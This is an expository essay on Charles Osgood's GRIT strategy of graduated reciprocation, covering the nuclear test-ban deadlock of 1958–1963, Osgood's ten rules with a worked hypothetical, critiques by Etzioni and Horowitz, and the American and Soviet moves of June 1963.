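# Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, the 1963 American and Soviet initiatives, and unilateral restraint in AI

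## The nuclear arms race and the deadlock over tests before 1963

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, is a method for easing a conflict between two rivals that do not trust each other. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other side to reciprocate. The size of the next step depends on the reply. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the method in 1962 as a way to slow the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scholars still disagree about whether the two governments' moves between June and October 1963 show that it works. The question matters again in 2026 because AI developers face a similar choice about whether to slow down before their competitors do.

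The United States exploded the first nuclear device in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, several years earlier than the Americans had expected. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), American officials thought from the start that the country could not do without nuclear weapons, but they disliked depending on them and kept looking for a way to control them. Tests were the most visible part of the race. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One of them, the American "Bravo" shot of 1954, had the force of about a thousand Hiroshima bombs, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protest against fallout then spread around the world, and a ban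 on tests became a serious political demand.

### Two readings of the arms race

The security dilemma is one explanation for why the American and Soviet governments kept building weapons that both feared. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the term for a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. They arm in turn, and the first state sees their arming as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if no state wants a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nuclear warheads were hard to classify this way, because a lighter warhead looks the same from abroad whether its owner plans to strike first or only to strike back.

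The Cold War could be read in two ways. On the deterrence reading, the Soviet Union was an ambitious power that would push wherever it met weakness, so American restraint would invite more pressure. President John F. Kennedy took this view in a March 1962 broadcast, arguing that if the United States held back from testing, Soviet leaders would attribute it to "a failure of will" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). On the spiral reading, two frightened powers were provoking each other, and restraint by one might calm the other.

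Some evidence also supported the spiral reading. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin defended his country's tests by saying that the Americans were ahead and wanted to destroy the Soviet Union. That could have been propaganda, but a remark in the later memoirs of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is harder to dismiss. In a passage that Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival who keeps arming fits both readings, which makes it hard to choose a policy. Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger took both seriously, warning that holding back from tests could make the United States look weak, while testing could make the arms race look out of control.

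### Why neither side would stop first

Game theorists describe the same trap with the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Suppose each government ranks four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell below, the American ranking comes first.

| | Soviet Union halts tests | Soviet Union tests |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
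| **United States tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Soviet Union halts its tests, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by testing and 3 by halting. If the Soviet Union tests, the United States gets 2 by testing and 1 by halting. Testing is better for the United States either way, and the Soviet government can reason the same way, so both test and get 2 when they could have had 3 by halting. Kennedy described nearly all of these payoffs in his broadcast, saying that a country that refrains cannot match the gains of one that tests, but that the race is in check when everyone refrains.

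The two readings of the Cold War differ over one of these assumed rankings, which is whether a government would most like to test alone or to have both sides stop. In the first case, it will cheat whenever it can. In the second, it tests only because it fears being left behind, and it will stop once it feels sure the other side will too. Jervis argued more broadly from the game that cooperation becomes more likely as the harm from being exploited falls, the gains from mutual restraint rise, and each side comes to expect restraint from the other.

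A treaty is the usual solution because it makes each side's halt conditional on the other's. But negotiating one creates the same dilemma on a smaller scale. A negotiator who lowers a demand before anyone has signed gets nothing in return, and the opponent can treat the new figure as the starting point for the next round. Each delegation therefore has reason to wait for the other, and if both wait, talks can go on for years. The three nuclear powers' test-ban conference in Geneva met 353 times before it broke up in January 1962.

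### The halt of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union made the first public move. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told the Chinese premier that his government had unilaterally halted all its tests as of 31 March and had asked the Americans and British to join. He said that if they went on testing, the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound by the halt.

Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that it was "peculiar" for the Soviet Union to stop testing just after a series "of unprecedented intensity" and to reserve the right to start again if the United States carried out a series it had long since announced. The complaint was fair, because the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping then, while the United States would have had to give up a planned programme to match it. The halt still put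 political pressure on Washington, and Eisenhower's reply offered talks between technical experts on how to monitor a ban.

Those experts, including Soviet scientists, met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor. The day after they finished, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume its own.

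All three countries hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The Americans and British then stopped, but the Soviet Union continued for a few more days. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that the continued Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would maintain the halt "for the time being" in the hope that the Soviet Union would follow. Soviet tests did stop. American patience may have helped, or the Soviet Union may simply have finished its planned tests. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that Moscow wanted to roughly match the Western test count for the year.

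Both countries then refrained from testing without a formal agreement. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American commitment would lapse at the end of the month. He considered the country free to test but promised to give notice first, and it did not test. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and put those under a temporary moratorium. The leaders were to meet in Paris in May to settle how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance to reach an agreement in Paris was lost.

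Khrushchev ended the moratorium on tests on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In the next two months the Soviet Union set off more than 40 explosions, including one of over fifty megatons, the largest ever. Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume on 5 September. Military chiefs in both countries had been pressing for tests, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to abandon the moratorium even before the Soviet Union did.

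None of the three powers had conducted a confirmed test for nearly three years, even though the moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. But Kennedy concluded that the side that broke such a truce would always have a head start. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for months while still negotiating, and he thought a democracy could not do the same because its top scientists would not wait for an experiment that might never happen. In his March 1962 broadcast, he vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" and announced American tests in the atmosphere.

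Some of the people around Kennedy had doubted that the United States needed to respond to the Soviet tests with its own. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country could refrain from testing in the atmosphere at that point without endangering its security. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not think the West had to copy the Soviet Union, though he eventually lent Christmas Island in the Pacific for the American tests. The American series ran from 25 April to 3 November 1962. Together the two powers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

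### How many inspections?

Talks on a full test ban kept running into one technical problem, which Kennedy (1962) described in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* as the difference between detecting an event and identifying it. Seismographs could detect and locate a significant underground explosion, but most of the records could equally have come from an earthquake. To confirm the cause, inspectors had to visit the site, study the rocks and drill. Soviet officials replied that instruments on each country's own soil were enough and that inspectors would be spies.

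Kennedy called the fear of espionage unjustified. Inspectors would see at most one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in a year, under constant Soviet observation. But the suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford found that the hope of opening Soviet society to outside observers strongly influenced American thinking about inspection under Eisenhower. If Khrushchev's memoirs are right about how weak his forces were, even an honest inspector could have harmed him.

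The dispute shrank to an argument over a number. These are the yearly inspections on Soviet territory that each side would accept, as Burr and Montford, Kennedy's letters and Time's *Test Ban Chronology* give them:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

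The Soviet Union went back to accepting two or three inspections after the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and for some days the two countries were close to nuclear war. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles. In their closing messages, he and Kennedy both wrote that they wanted progress on arms control, and on 19 December Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle.

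Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer on inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported his account. Kennedy, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), corrected the figure and said he had hoped for a Soviet move to match the American one. Khrushchev answered that he saw no need for inspections and had already taken "a serious step in your direction". Each leader believed that he had made a concession and received nothing in return.

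In the 1963 *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, Macmillan wrote that "strictly it is the Russian turn to move", since the Soviet Union had gone from no inspections to three and the West had come down from twenty to seven. He estimated that if there were some 25 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union, seven inspections would give about a one in four chance of catching a single secret test, and three inspections about one in nine. He noted that a series of tests would be easier to catch. If five of the 25 tremors were secret tests and inspectors picked sites at random, three inspections would find at least one of the tests about half the time, and seven would do so 84 percent of the time. Whether a government would risk cheating at the lower odds of being caught, and how much it would gain from secret tests, were matters of judgment.

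Kennedy was privately ready to consider six inspections or even five. But Macmillan warned that if Kennedy publicly offered five and Khrushchev refused, it would be "very bad politically" for the president. The Joint Chiefs already opposed a full ban, and their testimony against a treaty could sink it in the Senate. Khrushchev also wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would be easy, while Kennedy, in his *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, was reluctant to agree on a number before he knew how the inspections would work. In August 1962, the Western governments had also offered a fallback treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and so needed no inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it.

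On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to Khrushchev. In the letter, published in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), they said that both sides might feel unable to advance because it would look like "surrendering some point of substance" with no treaty in return. They proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev's first reaction was discouraging, according to the press report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, but at the end of April he agreed to receive a personal representative of Kennedy's in June. On 23 May opposition members of the House of Commons asked why a few inspections should stand in the way of a treaty. R. A. Butler answered for Macmillan that the government's scientists still thought three inspections too few and that Khrushchev's latest reply was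 under study, according to Hansard (1963).

Both governments said they wanted a test ban, and each could point to concessions it had made. Conceding again looked like giving in, so each waited for the other to move. Since 1959, Osgood had been working on how one side could move first without surrendering.

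## Osgood's proposal and its rules, 1959–1962

Charles Osgood, a professor of psychology and communications at the University of Illinois, published *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1959. In 1960 his institute issued an 82-page paper, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction: a key to initiative in foreign policy*, and in 1962 the university's press published his short book *An alternative to war or surrender*. While doodling at a conference, he noticed that the initials of his method's name spelled GRIT, which he liked because it suggested the determination and patience the method would need.

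Osgood wanted to end the standoff in which each government waited and tried to make the other concede. He modeled his proposal on the arms race, in which governments answer each other's missiles without a treaty requiring it. He reasoned that the same process could reduce tension if one government began with small friendly acts. In the 1962 book, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted at length, he called this "an arms race in reverse". He also wrote that GRIT "is more like courtship than marriage", because each side moves in its own way while watching the other, without having to agree on the steps in advance.

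Osgood called each step a unilateral initiative. In October 1961 he spoke to Tocsin, a Harvard student group concerned with disarmament. The student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, gives his working definition as a military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that it would also warn the Soviet Union of an American attack, a warning that a government planning to strike first would have no reason to provide.

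### Why rivals disbelieve friendly acts

Osgood thought each side's picture of the other was a large part of the problem. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he traced this to a habit of mind he called "psycho-logic". People find it easier to combine ideas that match than ideas that clash. In experiments, they produced sentences like "Tom is tall and strong" much faster than sentences like "Tom is tall but weak".

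He argued that people treat nations the same way. If we are good, our enemy must be bad, and so must whatever our enemy does. A country may see nothing wrong with sending troops to a friendly state on its enemy's border, yet be outraged when the enemy does the same. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies. They assumed that two bad countries must be on the same side, so the quarrel had to be a Communist trick.

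A friendly act by an enemy is a mismatch of this kind, and the easiest way to remove it is to reinterpret the act as propaganda, a trap, or a sign that the enemy can no longer keep up. Eisenhower's complaint about the timing of the 1958 Soviet test halt followed this pattern. He was right about the facts, and suspicion of a single friendly act is often reasonable, which makes the problem harder.

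Osgood wrote that people under stress fall back on their strongest habits, so leaders in a dangerous confrontation become less likely to find a new way out of it. He cited studies in which groups making decisions under stress considered fewer alternatives and did less to test their beliefs against reality.

Osgood's remedy was for a government to make a long series of public promises and keep them. Suppose it announces ten conciliatory acts over a year, gives a date for each, and carries them all out on time, including those its rival ignores. An observer would find it harder to dismiss the acts as a trap, because they continue without yielding any advantage, as propaganda, because the deeds keep matching the words, or as weakness, because the government's main forces are still in place. Osgood compared the effect to "steady pounding on a nail". He expected the largest change to come when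 the rival reciprocated, because he thought nothing softens an opponent as much as its own freely chosen friendly act.

The experiments measured how quickly individuals join two adjectives, not how a foreign ministry judges a rival. In the 1961 talk, Osgood supported that second claim with an observation about newspapers. Early that year the Soviet Union had returned the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy had repeated that U-2 flights over Soviet territory had ended. Osgood saw a marked change afterwards in how each country's editorials portrayed the other, though editorial tone may change more readily than military plans.

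### The ten rules

Osgood revised his rules over the years. Clinton St. Quarterly quoted six from the 1962 book. By 1980 he listed ten, and Bidgood, in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), noted that the ten put much more weight on protecting the side that moves first if the other side cheats. The list here follows Osgood's wording of 1983, which gives his reasons for each. Four of the rules are there to keep the initiator safe:

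1. Keep the power to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A country that can always do unacceptable damage in return can afford to take small risks elsewhere. Osgood wanted governments to make clear that these weapons were for retaliation only, and to keep no more of them than deterrence required.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack in proportion. Where the two sides face each other, their forces should be roughly equal, but both can be smaller. The first steps belong in the calmest regions, and later ones can reach the tense ones.
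3. Match the risk of each step to the reply so far. If the other side answers with something of suitable size, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the steps continue at about the same level of risk.
4. Vary the kind of step and the place. Repeated concessions over submarines, or in Europe, would leave a weak point there. They would also press the rival in the same spot every time and narrow its choice of replies.

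Three more are meant to draw a reply:

5. Show a sincere intent to reduce tension, and do not mix conciliatory steps with threats. Osgood argued that people cannot respond to a threat and a promise at once, so each makes the other less believable. He wanted leaders to signal the change of policy at the start, and then to control it as tightly as they would control a war. The U-2 flight of May 1960 had shown how much a single hostile act can undo.
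6. Announce each step publicly, a reasonable time ahead, as part of a declared policy. Notice prevents alarm, and the declared policy helps the rival to interpret the step. Osgood warned against opening with a large and sudden concession, which the rival could take for a loss of confidence and a reason to be more aggressive.
7. Invite a reply in some form, but do not dictate it. An open invitation brings the pressure of world opinion to bear. An exact demand implies punishment if the other side refuses.

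The last three are meant to convince the rival that the steps are real:

8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. This is the best proof of sincerity, and the government has already limited its risk by choosing a safe step before announcing it.
9. Continue for a considerable time, even without a reply. The acts may be small, but the pressure to answer builds up. Osgood admitted that this feature "raises the hackles of most military men".
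10. Choose steps that are clear in meaning and easy to check. Rivals keep secrets from each other and can misread deeds as well as words. Early steps carry little risk, so a government can pick ones whose meaning is obvious, and these may gradually weaken the resistance to inspection.

In the test-ban talks, the two sides had tried to agree on inspection before either gave anything up. Osgood proposed starting with acts that needed little or no inspection and letting trust in verification grow from there.

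The 1962 book also contained a rule, missing from the later list, that the rival should be unable to predict the field, place or time of the next step until it was announced. Osgood probably wanted to prevent the rival from preparing to exploit the step. The rule is compatible with announcing steps in advance, since the rival still has time to absorb the news between the announcement and the step.

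Khrushchev's 1958 halt breaks several of these rules. Its timing made it look as if the Soviet Union was giving up nothing, and his condition that the others stop too made the invitation close to a demand.

Later writers have questioned publicity more directly than any other part of Osgood's method. Osgood wanted world opinion to press the rival into replying, but a rival that feels this pressure has some reason to suspect a propaganda stunt. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) studied three American and Soviet cases from 1969 to 1991. They agree with Osgood that a government should visibly carry out its step even if nobody answers or believes it. But they advise it to discuss the step privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as a stunt.

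The requirements for the size of a step also conflict. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Bunn wrote that each step has to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Some steps may be too small to convince anyone and still too large for a nervous general staff to accept.

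Osgood also did not specify how long a "considerable period" lasts or how large an "appropriate" reply must be. A government that has waited a year without an answer cannot tell from the rules whether to persist or conclude that the method has failed. This flexibility is useful to a statesman, but it makes the method hard to test.

### Four steps and three replies

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. Two rival states, A and B, share a long border and patrol the same coast, and each has more than enough nuclear missiles to retaliate. A's government scores each possible step by how much A would lose if B took full advantage of it. A loss of 100 points would endanger A's defence, and A decides never to risk losing more than 20 points in any one field.

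A starts with a small step. In March it announces that in April it will pull 2,000 soldiers back from a quiet stretch of the border, with foreign journalists watching. It calls this the first of several steps to reduce tension and invites B to respond however it likes. A could lose 5 points if B exploits the withdrawal, and A's advisers think there is a 40 percent chance of that, so the expected loss is 2 points. A withdraws the soldiers on the promised day, and in May B pulls back 2,000 of its own.

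This is a full reply, so A can take a larger step. Its advisers now put the chance of exploitation at 20 percent, so a step with 10 points at stake carries the same expected loss as the first, 2 points. This is one way to understand Osgood's remark that the relative risk "remains roughly constant" while the steps grow. A announces that it will close one of its plants that make uranium for warheads and let foreign experts confirm the closure. B replies by ending its jamming of A's radio broadcasts.

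Osgood accepted a reply in any form, so a different kind of act still counts. Because the act here is much smaller than A's step, A treats it as a partial reply, welcomes it without complaining about its size, and keeps the next step at 10 points.

For the third step, A moves to a new field. It announces that it will withdraw its patrol ships from a little-used strait for three months and then begin giving B advance notice of its missile tests. When the ships leave, B sends its own ships into the strait and lands 200 marines on an uninhabited island that both countries claim. A has kept a navy that can deal with this, and it responds in proportion. It sends its ships back and cuts off supplies to the island until the marines leave, but it does not attack B's ports or reverse its earlier steps. It also explains publicly why the ships have returned.

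A begins the fourth step, giving notice of missile tests, on the promised date. Osgood wrote in 1962 that initiatives should continue regardless of "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere". A's advisers now again estimate a 40 percent chance of exploitation, so A reduces new steps to 5 points until B responds better.

A's losses stay small because it spread its concessions. If it had made all four, worth 5, 10, 10 and 5 points, in the same strait, B could have exploited 30 points at once, well above A's limit. The rules do not settle whether A broke its promise to keep its ships away for three months when it brought them back early. A could have said at the outset that the ships would return if B moved in, but that would have sounded like a threat, and Osgood wanted to keep threats out of the process.

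A more serious weakness of the arithmetic is the assumption that B's behaviour at low stakes predicts its behaviour at high stakes. Bidgood cites Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures this, since the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. A patient exploiter would reciprocate the first two steps in order to be offered a bigger third one. Keeping every step within the limits of safety lets A survive such a rival but does not help A recognise one. Later theorists worked on that problem by studying costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a friendly one.

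### Gradualism and unilateral disarmament

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, proposed a related strategy called gradualism in his 1962 book *The Hard Way to Peace*. One side begins with a series of limited gestures that require no reciprocation and serve only to start building communication and trust. Arms reductions follow. Etzioni called this a "maximum gain, minimum regret" strategy because little is lost if a gesture fails.

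Osgood also told governments to continue for a time without a reply, so the two methods look alike at the start. But Osgood wanted every step, including the first, to invite an answer, and he used the answer to set the size of the next step. Etzioni treated the opening gestures as preparation, so the initiator would learn less from a lack of answers at that stage. Gradualism therefore requires less sacrifice at the start, but a hostile government can easily dismiss gestures that give up nothing.

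Etzioni's goals went further than Osgood's rules required. *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that in a Harvard talk in February 1962 he asked for a "synchronized treatment" of the Cold War, the arms race and their underlying conflicts, including foreign aid to help groups of poor countries develop together. He wanted the two sides to cut conventional arms first, because they were the weapons of armed subversion, and nuclear arms second. He saw arms control as a temporary freeze before the weapons were abolished altogether. *The Communitarian Foreign Policy of Amitai Etzioni* (Gvosdev, 2014) relates this to Etzioni's general habit of breaking a complex goal into small, discrete steps because he thought change lasted longer that way.

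Neither man was proposing unilateral disarmament, although opponents could easily confuse the ideas. Unilateral disarmament did have defenders at the time, including the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, whose essay "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament" appeared in the arms control issue of Daedalus (1960). W. H. Ferry argued for it in a letter to a Santa Barbara newspaper in January 1960 and later in a pamphlet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation.

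In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished three policies. Unilateral disarmament is the rapid dismantling of a country's armed forces, or at least of its thermonuclear weapons, whatever the other side does. Its supporters admitted the danger but thought a continued arms race more dangerous. A unilateral initiative is far more limited, and it "only urges" the other side to do the same. Under unilateral arms limitation, a country sets fixed levels for its own forces, publishes its budgets and stockpiles, and often states what it will do if a rival takes advantage. This policy aims to regulate a conflict more than to end it.

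Following Osgood's rules is much less risky than disarming. If a rival exploits the government's restraint, the government loses only what it gave up in one small step, whereas a disarmed country has nothing left to respond with.

### Objections in the early 1960s

The belief that conciliation looks like weakness predated Osgood's book. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Protracted Conflict*, published in April 1959, warned that the Communists were counting on war-weary democracies to accept a settlement without looking closely at its terms. Such a truce could weaken Western resistance so much that it would amount to "a decisive victory for Communism". Kennedy appealed to the same fear in his March 1962 broadcast. Critics later used much the same arguments against détente, the easing of tension between continuing rivals.

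Osgood answered by separating conciliation from disarmament. A rival has little reason to think a government is collapsing if that government keeps its power to retaliate, announces a deliberate policy and begins with small steps. This answer can reassure a general who worries about the military balance, but it does less for someone who fears that the Western public will relax, because a successful GRIT campaign is supposed to make people relax.

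Critics could also object that the method rewards aggression, since a rival that gives nothing still receives one concession after another. Osgood's reply is that a rival that ignores the steps gets more small ones of about the same risk, while one that answers gets larger ones, so it gains more by answering. The initiator also keeps the forces it needs to meet an attack. Still, a rival that wants only small advantages could go on collecting them for as long as the initiator persists, and Osgood did not say when to stop. He was generally impatient with such criticism, and complained at Harvard that the government spent far less on thinking up initiatives than on paying "experts" to explain why they would fail.

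Horowitz objected from a friendlier position. He admired the idea and thought it too early to abandon, but he subtitled his essay "A Strategy in Search of a Theory". In his view the supporters of unilateral steps shared their theory with those who wanted negotiated disarmament, and disagreed with them only about tactics. He thought they also relied on some doubtful assumptions:

- American and Soviet society were becoming more alike, so the Soviet Union would be willing to follow an American lead. Horowitz thought that coexistence might just as easily sharpen the competition, and that the Cold War was a conflict of national interests which goodwill could not dissolve.
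- Officials would respond reasonably. Horowitz pointed out that people under stress often do not, especially when reasonable behaviour brings them little reward.
- The public would come round. He expected workers in arms factories, whose jobs depended on the Cold War, to fear such a policy more than they feared the arms race.
- Altruism is as strong a motive as self-interest.

The assumption about similar societies fits Osgood's rules much less well than it fits Etzioni, who expected ideological tension to fade as the two sides found points of convergence. Osgood's rules require only that the rival would like to avoid a nuclear war and can notice a pattern in the other side's actions. They do not depend on altruism, since half the method consists of precautions against a selfish opponent. Osgood, too, started from the observation that officials can be irrational. He thought that stress made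 leaders rigid, and that small safe steps could reduce it before anyone had to make a difficult decision.

The point about arms workers is harder to answer. Osgood's ten rules concern the opponent, and none deals with opposition at home, although a president who began such a policy would face the Senate, military chiefs and an election. Osgood did get some access to the government. According to Bidgood, he sat on the Social Science Advisory Board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

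Horowitz and Osgood also disagreed about what should come first. Horowitz wanted the two powers to begin with limited agreements, such as a pact to cut military spending by a set amount each year, and expected unilateral steps to become easier once negotiations were going well. Osgood thought unilateral initiatives could give negotiations the momentum they lacked. Five years of test-ban talks without a treaty gave some support to his view, but there was little evidence yet that his method would do better. He later gave an example from the Berlin crisis of 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range and then pulled back in stages, each side responding to the other. He conceded that such moves were nearly always isolated and tentative and had never reflected a real change in basic strategy.

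## The American and Soviet moves of June to October 1963

The two governments had already made several small moves before Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, where most accounts of the sequence start. Jacobson and Stein report that on 5 April, near the end of a hostile speech in Geneva, Tsarapkin said the Soviet Union would consider an American proposal for a direct communications link between the two capitals. On 8 May American officials announced plans for three small nuclear explosions in Nevada, then cancelled them five days later. Also in May, the two countries renewed an agreement on cooperation in nuclear research, and Soviet jamming of Western radio stations began to ease. Khrushchev kept writing to Kennedy and Macmillan, and on 8 June he agreed to talks in Moscow.

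The speech was the first of these moves that a leader presented as part of a policy change. The table lists the main steps from then until spring 1964, with a rough judgment of the sacrifice each one involved.

| Date | Move | How it became public | Cost to the side that made it | What answered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy promises not to be first to resume atmospheric tests | Speech | Low for a year, since no American series was ready | The Soviet Union also refrains, without a pledge |
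| 11 June | The Soviet Union lets the Security Council send observers to Yemen | Vote | Low | The United States stops contesting Hungary's credentials |
| 12 June | *Izvestia* prints Kennedy's speech, and jamming ends at about this time | No announcement | Some control over what citizens read and hear | No distinct reply |
| 15 June | Khrushchev says the Soviet Union has stopped building strategic bombers | Statement | Low, as missiles were replacing bombers | No distinct reply |
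| 20 June | Both sides agree on the hotline | Signed memorandum | Low | Joint step |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a ban that leaves out underground tests | Speech | A demand he had held for years | London and Washington signal acceptance on 3 July |
| 5 August | Three governments sign the test-ban treaty | Signed treaty | High, as all three give up atmospheric tests | Joint step |
| 19 September | The Soviet Union accepts a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | UN speech | Low | Kennedy agrees to talks the next day |
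| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint expedition to the moon | UN speech | Nothing unless the Soviet Union accepts | No acceptance |
| 9 October | Kennedy allows wheat sales to the Soviet Union | Statement | Criticism at home, offset by the income | Soviet purchases from January 1964 |
| 13 December | Khrushchev announces a smaller military budget | Speech | Hard for outsiders to check | American defence cuts |
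| 20 April 1964 | Three governments cut production of material for warheads | Simultaneous statements | Moderate | Joint timing, separate pledges |

### The speech at American University

Kennedy had decided in the spring to give a speech about peace. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, had recently visited Khrushchev and told him at Kennedy's request that the president really wanted a test ban. On 30 April Cousins wrote to Kennedy that a speech at that time might affect Soviet policy.

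In *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He praised Russian achievements in science and space and recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War. He said both countries were caught in a cycle in which "suspicion on one side breeds suspicion on the other". But he also blamed most of the world's tension on Communists trying to impose their system on other countries, and he repeated the American commitment to defend West Berlin.

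Kennedy then announced that high-level talks would shortly begin in Moscow, "looking toward early agreement on a comprehensive test ban treaty". He also said that the United States "does not propose to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere" as long as other states also refrained, and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

Kennedy's pledge was narrower than many later descriptions of it. It left out underground tests, though Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, wrote that Kennedy announced a unilateral halt to American nuclear testing. Some officials had proposed suspending underground tests too for a limited period, and Kennedy had refused. The pledge also depended on what "other states" did, so, read literally, a French or Chinese test in the atmosphere would have released the United States from it. Kennedy gave no end date, and he said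 in the same speech that such a declaration could not replace a binding treaty.

Kennedy's pledge not to test in the atmosphere also gave up little at first. As far as anyone knew, neither side had tested there since December 1962. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a Top Secret account written that summer, Kennedy made the pledge partly because his government expected the Soviet Union to begin another atmospheric series soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964. For about a year, then, the pledge ruled out nothing the United States could have done. Eisenhower had made much the same complaint about Khrushchev's halt in 1958. The longer-run risk was that American laboratories would relax while Soviet ones prepared in secret, as they had in 1961, and the United States would again start late.

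Kennedy faced the political risk sooner. Two weeks before the announcements, Senator Thomas Dodd and 33 other senators had sponsored a resolution calling for the same restraint, which gave Kennedy some protection. Even so, Craig Hosmer, a Republican member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, called the announcements a "soft policy" and predicted that "going hat in hand to Moscow" would achieve nothing (The Press, *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, 1963).

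### Soviet replies in June

The Soviet government newspaper *Izvestia* printed the speech in full, including the passages that criticised Communism. Real Time 1960s' *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry* dates this to 12 June and puts the paper's circulation at more than 4.5 million. Murrow reported the publication and reactions elsewhere to Kennedy that week in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963). French newspapers disliked the speech. A government paper in Ghana praised the test-ban offer but wrote that the passage blaming Communism would cause "many to giggle".

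Soviet jammers did not block any of Kennedy's speech when Western stations rebroadcast it in Russian. The jamming had been weakening since May, and *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) places its end in May and June. The speech may have sped up this change but cannot have started it, though in some popular accounts the Soviet authorities switched off their jammers for Kennedy.

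Accounts differ on when Khrushchev praised the speech. Jacobson and Stein, following Kennedy's adviser Schlesinger, wrote that he told the British opposition leader Harold Wilson straight after the broadcast that it was the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he used almost the same words to the American envoy, Averell Harriman, on 26 July, the day after negotiators finished the treaty. He may have said it twice. In public he was cooler at first. He told *Pravda* in mid-June that the speech had made "a favorable impression", but ruled out any inspections on Soviet soil.

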